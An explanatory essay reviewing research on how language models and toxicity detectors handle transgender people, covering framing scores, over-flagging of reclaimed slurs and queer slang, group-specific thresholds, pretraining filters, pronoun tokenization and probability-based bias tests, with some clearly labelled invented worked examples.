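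In this test, a headline counted as framed if human annotators had tagged it with any of nine themes, such as politics, mental health or gun control, so even a dry headline about a Senate vote on background checks would count. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore come from using a different definition of "framed" than the annotators did, much as Llama 3 may have used a different definition of "neutral" when it sorted TikTok videos. The test also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

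The confusion about emotion would be a particular problem for coverage of transgender people, since much of it concerns violence, family conflict and the loss of medical care. A sober report of a vigil has to mention that people wept. If a model treats the weeping as a sign of slant, it will rate coverage of people who suffer more as more slanted. This error could also push Caraballo's trend in either direction, depending on whether the earlier or the later articles contain more emotional language.

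Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, looked at another way models can go wrong. She took 9,830 articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news, had labelled left, centre or right. She used Llama 3.3 to score how positive each article was about each of its topics. She then estimated how much this sentiment shifted the experts' left-right labels, and those from Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, after allowing for which topics each article covered.

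Her comparison of sentiment towards Donald Trump and towards politics in general covered 1,424 articles. Between articles at the 25th percentile of warmth towards Trump and those at the 75th, the experts' labels moved 0.135 to the right, on a scale where 1 is a whole step from left to centre or from centre to right. The uncertainty interval for that shift just includes zero. The fine-tuned model's labels moved 0.158, plain GPT-4o-mini's 0.255 and Llama's 0.316, so the two models without fine-tuning reacted about twice as strongly as the experts. Llama had also supplied the sentiment scores, which might make its labels follow them too closely, but that can't explain GPT-4o-mini's larger shift.

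Six of the 20 most common topics had a significant effect on all four sets of labels, and each topic shifted all four in the same direction. All six were strongly partisan topics, such as the two main parties and health care. On other topics, the models sometimes disagreed about the direction of the effect. For example, Llama rated articles that were warmer towards the White House as more left-wing, while the other models rated them as more right-wing, though only Llama's shift was statistically significant.

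Transgender rights is among the most partisan topics in the United States, so the six partisan topics are probably the better guide. Results on those topics suggest that Caraballo's models correctly identify the direction of the change in coverage but may exaggerate its size. If her scores showed protective framing falling by 20 points, trained readers might find a fall of 10. That halving is a guess based on other models and a different task, and measuring the actual difference would require readers to score her articles.

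### Whether the word "transgender" changes the score

Neither these studies nor the TikTok test examined whether a model rates an article as more sensational because it mentions a transgender person.

In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same short BBC and Reuters news items while varying the reader's stated identity. In each prompt, the reader announced an identity and asked a question, such as how the news affected them. Combining 42 identities, including "Transgender / Nonbinary", with seven kinds of question produced 294 prompts per item for each model. The replies differed most across the eight gender and sexuality identities, with an average score of 0.070, compared with 0.055 for social class and similar categories and 0.039 for political ones. Emotional tone varied by about the same amount in every category.

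This gender result is hard to interpret. Haque and colleagues instructed the models to describe the news's impact on demographic groups, so they had asked for some tailoring. Their settings also list a method that compares replies by the words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. If the scores come from that method, a reply that repeats "transgender" counts as different even when the advice is identical. The gender figure is also an average over all eight identities, so it doesn't isolate the result for transgender readers. The researchers used no human annotators, and they say a high score is a reason for someone to read the replies, not proof of harmful bias.

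A direct test would change the person in the story instead. Take 400 short news articles in which someone's gender identity plays no part, such as reports of a road accident, a chess tournament or a planning dispute. Make two copies of each that differ by one word, so that "a teacher" in the first is "a transgender teacher" in the second. Give every copy to the model separately, with the same definition of "sensational", and count the answers. The following results are invented:

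| | Marked copy: sensational | Marked copy: neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked copy: sensational | 60 | 12 |
| Unmarked copy: neutral | 44 | 284 |

The model labels 104 of the marked copies sensational (26%) and 72 of the unmarked ones (18%), a difference of 8 percentage points. This difference comes only from the pairs in which the label changed. Adding the word changes 44 articles from neutral to sensational and 12 from sensational to neutral, and (44 − 12) / 400 is 8%. If the word made no difference, the 56 changes should split roughly evenly, and a split of 44 to 12 would almost never happen by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points. In this example, a news app that hid sensational stories would hide 32 more of the 400 articles if they mentioned that someone is transgender.

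The 8 points wouldn't all be bias against transgender people, since any unexpected detail might make a story look more sensational. The test therefore needs further copies of the story with "a Catholic teacher", "a deaf teacher" and "a cisgender teacher". If "Catholic" raised the share from 18% to 23%, 5 of the 8 points would be the effect of adding an irrelevant label of that sort, and the other 3 would be specific to "transgender".

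Human readers should score the same pairs. A reporter who mentions that a chess champion is transgender, when it is irrelevant to the chess, may be trying to provoke interest, and a careful reader could reasonably judge the article more sensational for it. If readers' answers also rose by 6 points, the model would be exaggerating a reasonable judgment. If their answers didn't change, the whole difference would need another explanation.

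Some of the controls that Haque and colleagues describe would also be useful here, such as asking the same question several times to see how often a model changes its answer, and rewording the prompt. Rewording is important because GPT-4's errors changed a lot from one prompt to another.

The test works less well when being transgender is the subject of the story. The Times pointed The Advocate to its reporting on a Kansas lawsuit over transgender people's driving licences, which would not make sense with the word "transgender" removed. A researcher could write a parallel article about another group's dispute over identity documents, but the two articles would differ in more than one word, and any of those differences could affect their scores.

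If models do add a fixed penalty for the word, it should have little effect on Caraballo's trend, because her articles from both 2014 and 2025 deal with transgender issues. The penalty would distort comparisons between subjects more, such as using the same models to test whether newspapers cover transgender people more sensationally than they cover immigrants.

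## When harmless text is flagged as harmful

A toxicity detector can learn to rate text as more toxic because it contains the word "transgender", even if no one intended it to. Such a bias does more damage in moderation than in a study of newspapers, because a platform may hide or delete a post whose score is too high.

### How a word becomes evidence of harm

Suppose a developer trains a detector on 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them toxic. The word "transgender" appears in 100 comments, and 60 of those are toxic, because the people in this invented sample who mention transgender people mostly do so to attack them. Across the whole sample, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1,000 to 9,000. Among comments with the word, they are 60 to 40. So the word multiplies the odds by

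$$\frac{60/40}{1000/9000} = 13.5$$

The detector gives "My neighbour fixed my bike" a 5% probability of being toxic. If it treats each word as separate evidence, adding "transgender" before "neighbour" raises that probability to 42%. Modern detectors read words in combination and can learn that the second sentence is friendly too, but only if their training data contain enough friendly sentences with the word "transgender".

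*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Amazon's, Microsoft's, Google's and Perspective. It concluded that these services, too, often rely on the names of groups to predict hate speech.

The people who label the training data can also add errors. An annotator who doesn't know that a community uses an old insult affectionately will mark an affectionate post as toxic, and the detector will learn the mistake. More labels from the same annotators will reinforce it. Chance and colleagues cite research in which amateur annotators marked more text as hate speech than experts did. Community members know the usage better, but they also disagree about the right label, as the low agreement among Chance and colleagues' own annotators showed.

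Even a detector trained on perfect labels would still misjudge some text, because it usually receives only the text, without information about who wrote it. The same words can be a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger.

### The QueerReclaimLex test

Dorn and colleagues built a collection called QueerReclaimLex to measure how much it matters who wrote a text, and whether detectors can take that into account. They started with tweets by nonbinary users that contained a slur and seemed to carry no malice, but still got a high toxicity score from Detoxify. Removing the slur from each tweet left 109 templates, including the one about wishing for another queer coworker. They filled the gap in each template with eight terms in turn, producing 872 texts. Five of the terms target people whose gender falls outside social norms, and the other three, including "queer", mainly concern sexuality.

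Six transgender or nonbinary annotators judged the texts, two to each text. They judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets (an insider) and if its author did not (an outsider). They called 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Dorn and colleagues then dropped 88 cases in which the two annotators gave opposite answers, so the test leaves out some of the hardest judgments.

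Part of that gap comes from the definition of harm given to the annotators. Nine of its eleven criteria, such as attacking or negatively stereotyping a minority, apply only to outsiders. An insider's post counted as harmful only if it put someone in reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. Some people would disagree with this definition, since insiders sometimes use these words to hurt one another. The annotators did find insiders' posts more harmful when the author used the slur for somebody else. They never found them harmful when the author was recalling a time someone had used it.

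The team tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and three language models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The language models got three kinds of prompt. The first contained the definition of harm and the text. The second also stated whether an insider or an outsider had written it. The third added four worked examples, each with an explanation of the right answer.

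Dorn and colleagues published precision, recall and F1 but not false-positive rates. Those rates can be estimated for the 464 texts whose wording made it clear that an insider was speaking (such as "some of us are..."). Every recall figure for these texts is a multiple of one fifteenth, so almost certainly 15 of them were harmful and 449 harmless. The first column below is calculated from those counts, with a margin of error of two or three points.

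| Program and prompt | Clear insiders' harmless texts flagged | Outsiders' harmful texts found |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 19% | 28% |
| Mistral, text only | 27% | 32% |
| Detoxify | 45% | 47% |
| Llama 2, text only | 47% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5, text only | 56% | 64% |
| Mistral, author stated | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 2, author stated | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, author stated | 35% | 80% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 5% | 49% |
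| Llama 2, author and examples | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 15–23% | 53% |

(GPT-3.5's last row has a range because its published precision and F1 don't agree with each other.)

In the first five rows, programs that catch more abuse also flag more harmless posts, in about the same proportion. This is nearly unavoidable, because the two columns largely use the same texts with different supposed authors, and a program that isn't given the author has to score a text the same way each time. Those rows therefore mostly measure how strict each program is.

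Stating who wrote each text helped some models more than others. Llama 2 found far more of the outsiders' harmful texts but still flagged nearly half of the clear insiders' harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did better on both measures, while Mistral flagged fewer texts of both kinds. When given the worked examples, Llama 2 cut its false flags by two thirds and still found 81% of the outsiders' harmful texts, the best result in the table.

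The choice of slur also affected the three language models' scores much more than the annotators' scores. The choice among the eight terms used to fill the gap explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores, but at least 19% in each model's scores when the model was given only the text. The models' share fell as the prompt supplied more context. This would make sense if the models had learned a penalty for each word and relied on it when the prompt gave little other information.

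Dorn and colleagues' most quoted finding is that no model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on the clear insiders' texts. Cohen, in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news article from the institute where Dorn works, misreads this as models being "right less than 24% of the time". The run that scored 0.24, Mistral with examples, labelled about 93% of those texts correctly. Its F1 was low because it found only five of the 15 harmful texts and flagged about 21 harmless ones. Accuracy overstates its performance, though, since a program that never flagged anything would score 97%. The low F1 also doesn't show that models treat clear insiders worse than other authors, because precision, which F1 includes, falls when harmful texts are rarer. The better reason for concern is that GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the harmless texts by people who were plainly talking about themselves (first column).

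### Newer models and commercial tools

In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues measured both kinds of error. On a collection of mostly implicit hate, which insults groups without using slurs, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On a collection of short posts with explicit language, it wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones. Across the services they audited, they found that reclaimed slurs and replies to abuse were flagged too often, and implicit hate against LGBTQ people too rarely.

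The audit's results for LGBTQ text depended on the collection. On long public comments, Amazon's service, OpenAI's and Perspective were worse at telling hateful text from harmless text about LGBTQ people than about any of the seven other groups. On the short explicit posts, Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's services did best on LGBTQ text. The audit has no separate figures for transgender people.

Harmless queer slang can score high for toxicity even when it contains no slur. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. One classifier, which developers use to filter training data for language models, flagged 7.8% of them as toxic, and another flagged 31.2%. The high-scoring terms included "throw shade", drag slang for a subtle insult. Both classifiers are small and fairly old. Veloso and colleagues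 didn't run them on harmless slang from other groups, such as gamers or soldiers, so the figures don't show how much of the problem is specific to queer speech.

The most recent test of reclaimed slurs is the 2026 audit by Chance and Chang. Community members had judged about 59% of its posts to be reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers put definitions in the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. This is partly because its developers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, but Chance and Chang point out that platforms increasingly reuse such tools in this way.

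None of the three slurs in that audit is specifically anti-transgender, and nobody appears to have rerun QueerReclaimLex on 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from the anti-gay slur. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the share of community annotators who would report each post. Across all three slurs, the scores were closer to the annotators' judgments when the author was assumed to be an outsider (an average gap of 0.22, against 0.30 for an insider). For the anti-gay slur, the scores matched those judgments poorly under either assumption (0.30 and 0.31), so a wrong assumption about the author was not the main problem. One of the posts Perspective overrated most was about smoking and used the word in its British sense of "cigarette".

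### From scores to removed posts

Evidence about removals is scarcer and older than evidence about high scores. Dorn and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Oliver Haimson and others in which platforms removed disproportionately many posts by transgender users, often after mislabelling them "adult" or "toxic". They also cite a comparison in which Perspective, a tool The New York Times has used on its comment section, rated tweets by contestants on a drag-queen television show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

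An earlier study by Dorn, which Cohen also describes, found that nonbinary Twitter users received higher toxicity scores and fewer likes and followers than men and women did. These findings do not show that moderation caused the lower engagement, and the nonbinary users also posted less.

Sensitive words can also change what a chatbot writes. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 23,347 sentences containing rude or offensive expressions, including transphobic slurs, and asked it only to paraphrase them. It refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts, but it toned the language down. Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the paraphrases of taboo sentences 1.7 steps more polite than the originals.

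Someone who wants to reword a complaint about being insulted needs the insult to stay in, though removing a slur from a threat may be welcome. In one of Ferrara and colleagues' examples, a letter greets its reader with an anti-gay slur, and the model changes the greeting to "Hello, individual". The original looks like a letter to Dan Savage, a gay advice columnist who used to ask his readers to address him that way.

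Tint (2025), in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, reports that seven models expressed more negative emotion in response to prompts with queer slang. The prompts were 500 random pairs of questions from Quora, and Tint used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar each question was to a list of 57 slang terms. Few of the questions can have contained any queer slang, so the result is weak evidence of how models answer people who use it.

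### Separate cut-offs for separate groups

If a detector flags too many harmless texts about one group, the simplest remedy is to raise the cut-off for that group. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, tried this on a detector that finds stigmatising language in clinicians' medical notes. A false positive here is an ordinary note that the detector flags as demeaning the patient.

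Xue and colleagues searched 331,794 notes from a Boston hospital, dated 2008 to 2019, for terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary", then read the candidates. They ended up with 366 notes about "gender-expansive" patients, their umbrella term for transgender, nonbinary and similar identities, and 388 about other patients of roughly similar race, age and language. They labelled a note stigmatising if it cast doubt on the patient's credibility, blamed the patient for not following treatment, described the patient in demeaning terms or misgendered the patient. By that standard, 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatising, against 25.5% of the others. Without misgendering, the rate for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8%. The 62.3% and 41.8% figures may overstate the rate for gender-expansive patients in general, because a keyword search finds notes in which gender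 identity was already an issue.

As in the bicycle example, a detector trained on these notes can learn to rely on a single word, because "transgender" does predict the label. BERT, an older language model that the team fine-tuned, wrongly flagged 14 of the 27 harmless test notes about gender-expansive patients and only 5 of the 59 harmless notes about others, a gap of about 43 percentage points. The team's best model, a Longformer (built for long documents), wrongly flagged 7 of the 27 and 6 of the 59, a gap of about 16 points.

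Here is how separate cut-offs work, with invented scores for 20 notes:

| | Harmless notes | Stigmatising notes |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender patients | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Other patients | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |

With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the detector finds all ten stigmatising notes. It also flags two of the five harmless notes about transgender patients (40%) and one of the five about others (20%). Raising the cut-off to 0.62 for transgender patients lowers their false-positive rate to 20% as well, but the detector then misses the stigmatising note that scored 0.60. Lowering the cut-off for other patients to 0.25 would also equalise the rates, at 40% each, but without benefiting either group.

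Xue and colleagues used the training notes to find the pair of cut-offs that made the gap smallest while keeping the detector accurate, then applied them to 151 notes not used in training. The gap fell from 15.76 to 6.65 points, and overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.4%.

The counts behind those percentages are tiny. The new gap is consistent with the detector wrongly flagging 5 of 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients and 7 of 59 about other patients, which is two fewer and one more than before. The accuracy figures and the almost equal recall in the two groups imply that it also found one more stigmatising note in the first group and one fewer in the second. The improvement would have disappeared if a handful of notes had gone the other way, and Xue and colleagues urge caution about such small numbers. The method can clearly change a gap, but how well it works on this task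 is still unknown, and BERT lost more accuracy than the Longformer when the team equalised its error rates.

Leaving misgendering out of the definition narrowed the gap more than adjusting the cut-offs did. The Longformer's gap was then only 3.72 points before any adjustment. To spot misgendering, a detector has to work out the patient's gender from one part of a long note and compare it with pronouns elsewhere. A model that can't do this reliably may well rely on the word "transgender" instead.

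Separate cut-offs also require the system to know which group each text belongs to. Gender identity is often missing or wrong in hospital records, as Xue and colleagues note. A social platform would have to keep a list of its transgender users or guess who they are, and many of those users would have good reason to object to either.

### What looser filters let through

Transgender people are frequent targets of abuse, so a more lenient filter can also harm them. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the gain came from this general drop rather than a better ability to tell the two kinds of post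 apart, and that the drop raises the risk of missing real abuse.

GPT-3.5 shows a larger trade-off in QueerReclaimLex. Adding worked examples to the statement about the author reduced its false flags on insiders' texts, but also cut the share of outsiders' harmful texts that it found from 80% to 53%. Llama 2 had no such drop with the same examples, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Better information can help a detector reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a single cut-off reduces one kind but increases the other.

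Accurate information about who had written each post helped Llama 2. Platforms rarely have that information, and if they were more lenient with users whose profiles said they were transgender, harassers would soon make the same claim. Chance and Chang therefore suggest automating only the decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers. Platforms often outsource that work, and Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of moderators paid as little as $1.80 an hour to read distressing material.

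## What models learn about sex and gender

Toxicity detectors learn their mistakes from comments that people have labelled, but a language model learns much about transgender people before it is trained on any labels. This happens during pretraining, when the model learns to predict words in text taken mostly from the web. A cisnormative default could come from how often words appear in that text, which pages developers remove, or how the software splits rare words into pieces.

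### Word frequencies

People seldom mention what they take for granted. A local newspaper reporting a plumber's retirement won't call her cisgender, and will probably call her transgender only if that is the story. Even without any hostile text, a model trained on such writing would learn that descriptions of plumbers rarely mention gender identity, and that the word "transgender" appears more often with court cases and surgery than with plumbing.

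Some of the words involved are rare, including new pronouns such as "xe", which some nonbinary people use instead of "he", "she" or "they" (Tang et al., 2025, *Do They Understand Them?*). It is harder to show that word frequency causes a model's behaviour, because researchers can seldom change the training text and retrain the model.

Veloso and colleagues tested small models of the same design that other researchers had trained on 25 different collections of text. They measured how well each model predicted harmless queer slang, and all of them did worse on nonbinary and drag slang than on other queer slang. The models that predicted the slang better also tended to score worse on WinoQueer, a test of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. This correlation is weak (0.34, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.67) and may be due to chance. If it is real, text that mentions queer people more often may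 also contain more stereotypes about them, so adding more mentions wouldn't necessarily help.

### Pages that filters remove

Developers clean web text before training models on it. When Google built C4, the collection of web text for its T5 models, it dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words that includes "sex". This filter would remove a clinic's page that defines "transgender" by reference to the sex recorded at birth.

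Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined 100,000 of the pages that the C4 list had removed. Only about 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Of the identities they checked, pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), which found a similar pattern in a filter for captioned images, includes "transgender" among the words that the C4 list affects most.

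Lists of banned web addresses can also cause LGBT pages to be labelled "adult". In a French sample described in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), 1,063 of the 32,870 pages with that label came from the website of Têtu, an LGBT magazine.

The most direct figures on transgender people come from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list made up mainly of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

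Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences about each group the word list removes. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people, eight of them because of the word list, and 100 of 1,000 sentences about cisgender people, 50 of them because of the list. The list's rates are then 80% and 50%, much like the published ones, but it has removed 0.8% of the first group and 5% of the second. The list may well remove a larger share of sentences about transgender people, as the team believes and the results for C4 suggest, but the published rates can't establish that.

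Word lists may also matter less than other filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counts how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 word list removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. A quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a chosen set of good ones, removed 44.6% and 33.1%, respectively. The study gives no figures for transgender people. Developers still widely use quality filters, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these filters often exclude whole communities and subjects.

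Even proof that filters remove pages wouldn't show that the loss affects the finished model. Dodge and colleagues say that they have not shown a causal link between the text in C4 and the bias of models trained on it, and *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) notes that few studies have examined how filters affect model behaviour. A direct test would be to train one model on the filtered pages and an identical one on the unfiltered pages, then ask both the same questions about transgender people. Outsiders can't trace the connection for many well-known models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no description of harm filters for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Mixtral.

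### Rare words in pieces

A language model works with tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Most developers choose the tokens with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often appears side by side into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Common words such as "her" end up as single tokens, while rare ones such as "xir" (the equivalent form for someone who uses "xe") stay in pieces, in this case "x" and "ir".

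Filters can also affect a model's vocabulary. T5's developers built its vocabulary from the cleaned C4 text, which contained no pages with the word "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting pronouns such as "xe" into pieces does any harm. They gave small models from the open research family Pythia a person's name and pronouns, followed by a sentence with the pronoun missing. The smallest model chose correctly 97% of the time for "he", 72% for "she" and under 1% for "xe". They then trained it further on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed a tenth of the pronouns to "xe" forms. Accuracy on "xe" rose to 14.5% when those forms were still split into pieces, and to 37.8% when each form had its own token.

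Because the data were the same in both runs, the splitting must account for the difference. This is the best-supported causal link of the three, though it covers only one set of pronouns and models with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Whole tokens didn't solve the problem, since the same model still did better with "she", which it got right 83% of the time. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on identity words such as "genderqueer", so for those the link is only plausible.

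### The testosterone test

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) looked at what pretrained models had learned, whatever the cause. They tested 16 models with between 60 million and 70 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, four of Llama, and two models from Mistral, including Mixtral.

Each prompt was the start of a sentence that named one of ten sex characteristics, such as "The person who has testosterone is". Five of the characteristics were typically male (being male, a penis, a prostate, testosterone, XY chromosomes) and five were typically female. For each prompt, the team recorded the probability the model gave each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term that some Indigenous North Americans use).

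Most of these endings take more than one token. The probability of the whole is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing:

$$\log P(\text{nonbinary}) = \log P(\text{non}) + \log P(\text{bi} \mid \text{non}) + \log P(\text{nary} \mid \text{non, bi})$$

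With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Ending | Probability of each token | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.15, 0.04 | 0.006 | −1.90 − 3.22 = −5.12 |
| nonbinary | 0.001, 0.2, 0.95 | 0.00019 | −6.91 − 1.61 − 0.05 = −8.57 |

The difference between the two sums is 3.45, which means that "a man" is about 32 times as likely.

Every model gave its highest probability to either "a man" or "a woman" after each of the ten prompts. The largest Llama model and Mixtral matched the conventional pairing all ten times, ranking "a man" first after the five male characteristics and "a woman" first after the five female ones. The largest GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 models matched it for most of the prompts.

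Hafner and colleagues conclude that the models treat gender as binary and tied to biological sex. But a perfectly informed guesser would also score ten out of ten. If 990 of every 1,000 people with a prostate are men (an invented figure), the best single guess about someone with a prostate is always "a man". The ranking would reveal a distortion only if the model's odds were much more lopsided than the real ones, which are 99 to 1 in this example, and the team didn't compare the two. That comparison would be hard to make because a model may be more likely to write "a transgender woman" or "a nonbinary person", and the test counts neither.

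Testosterone is the weakest of the ten prompts, since women's bodies produce it too. In *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article for Oxford University, Hafner points out that a cisgender woman with polycystic ovary syndrome can have a raised level.

The team objects to the pairing whether or not it is accurate. They follow the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that language shapes which genders people can imagine. On this view, a system that repeats the most common pattern to millions of people strengthens that pattern, even if each guess is reasonable. But someone who thinks that "man" and "woman" should depend on sex would consider ten out of ten a perfect score.

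None of the team's prompts tested whether a model would contradict a stated identity, for instance by continuing "The transgender woman who has a prostate is" with "a man".

### Less likely than "pepperoni"

Hafner and colleagues tested whether models recognised the five identity words by comparing the words with 47 randomly chosen nouns for things other than people, including "windscreen", "courthouse" and "pepperoni". They measured how likely each noun was to follow the same prompts and used the median as a baseline. In the largest T5 model, all five identity words were consistently less likely than this baseline. The same was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" in several other models, including Mixtral. The team takes this as a sign that these models may not have learned that the words describe people.

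The baseline controls for length in letters, because the nouns have 9 to 13 letters and the identity words have 9 to 11. It doesn't control for how common a word is or how many tokens it is split into. The list includes "apartment" and "marketing", which are far more common than "genderfluid" in almost any collection of text. It also includes some very rare words, such as "inglenook" and "vibrissae", but the median is somewhere between these extremes.

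Extra tokens don't automatically make a comparison unfair. If "nonbinary" were a single token, a well-trained model would still give it a probability of 0.00019 in the example above. The comparison becomes unfair when a word appeared too rarely in training for the model to predict its later tokens. If the model gave "bi" a probability of 0.02 after "non" instead of 0.2, the whole word's probability would be ten times lower, even though the probability of "non" was the same.

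Grammar, on the other hand, should have favoured the identity words, since "The person who has testosterone is genderfluid" is a normal sentence, unlike "The person who has testosterone is courthouse". If an identity word is still less likely than most of the nouns, its probability must be very low, but that could be because the word is rare in all contexts.

A fairer test would compare the probability of the same word in different contexts. *Guilt by Association* (2026) does this for words such as "she" and "he", subtracting the result for a control prompt from the result for the prompt of interest. Suppose that "genderfluid" has a probability of one in a billion after "The person who has testosterone is" and one in a trillion after "The bicycle that has a bell is", and that "pepperoni" has a probability of one in 100 million after both. "Genderfluid" would rank below "pepperoni" in the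 original test, even though the model would have learned quite well what "genderfluid" describes, since it gives the word a probability a thousand times higher after the person prompt than after the bicycle prompt.

Word frequency also complicates stereotype tests. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch version of WinoQueer, found high bias scores for transgender and nonbinary identities in most models, but warns that a low score doesn't prove a model is fair, because it may reflect how common the words are.

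T5's poor results fit the idea that filters matter, since T5 is the only one of the five families trained on C4 alone. But T5 also differs from the others in design and vocabulary, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Gender identity in people's own speech

A model could handle the word "nonbinary" badly and still learn patterns in how nonbinary people talk. Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 6,172 transcripts from 168 YouTubers, cut them into short segments, and ran the segments through eight pretrained models, including the two versions of RoBERTa that Hafner and colleagues tested. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal numbers whether the speaker was a cisgender man or woman, a transgender man or woman, or nonbinary.

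Almost every probe had an F1 above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Scores were lowest for cisgender women and nonbinary speakers, so the difficulty did not depend only on whether a speaker was cisgender.

The probe may partly have been recognising individual speakers. The sample has only six transgender men and 13 transgender women, and the sizes of the training and test sets imply that Knupleš and colleagues divided the segments at random, with the same speakers in both. They hid words typical of each speaker, which lowered the scores by only about 0.05, but sentence patterns and favourite subjects would remain. Transgender and nonbinary speakers also talked more about LGBTQ+ issues. Testing the probe on speakers who were not in its training data would show how much of the result reflects gender identity.

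### The 110 illnesses

In the second half of their study, Hafner and colleagues reversed the order, so that the prompt states a gender, as in "The person who is transgender has", and the ending is one of 110 illness terms (40 mental and 70 physical). They compared each term's probability after an identity word with its probability after "a man".

If "anxiety" has a probability of 0.004 after "transgender" and 0.001 after "a man", the score is log(0.004/0.001), or 1.39. If "malaria" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0004, its score is −0.69. The score compares each illness with itself across the two phrases, so it doesn't matter that some have long or unusual names. This makes the illness test much more convincing than the comparison with nouns.

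Across the models, mental illnesses generally scored higher than physical ones after the transgender and nonbinary terms. The same pattern appeared for "a woman" in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but not in T5, Llama or Mixtral. Body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with a supposed flaw in one's appearance) was among the three most strongly associated illnesses eight times. In GPT-2, "transgender" raised the score for post-traumatic stress the most and made "coronavirus" less likely. The pandemic cannot explain the coronavirus result, because GPT-2's training text ends in 2017.

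The association could have several sources. Some of it may be accurate. Tang et al. cite research in which transgender and nonbinary people who were repeatedly misgendered had higher rates of anxiety and depression. Hafner and colleagues did not compare their results with medical knowledge, so they can't say how much of the association goes beyond the facts. Psychiatric vocabulary must also contribute, because the American diagnostic manual listed "gender identity disorder" until 2013 and has listed "gender dysphoria" since. A model might also confuse "dysphoria" with "dysmorphia", which looks similar and appears in similar articles.

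Comparing "genderqueer" with "a man" leaves another possible explanation. "A man" is an everyday phrase, whereas "genderqueer" appears more in academic and clinical writing, and any such word might make a sentence more likely to mention diagnoses. Adding "cisgender" to the prompts would test this, since it appears in similar writing but names the majority. "Left-handed" would also be a useful check.

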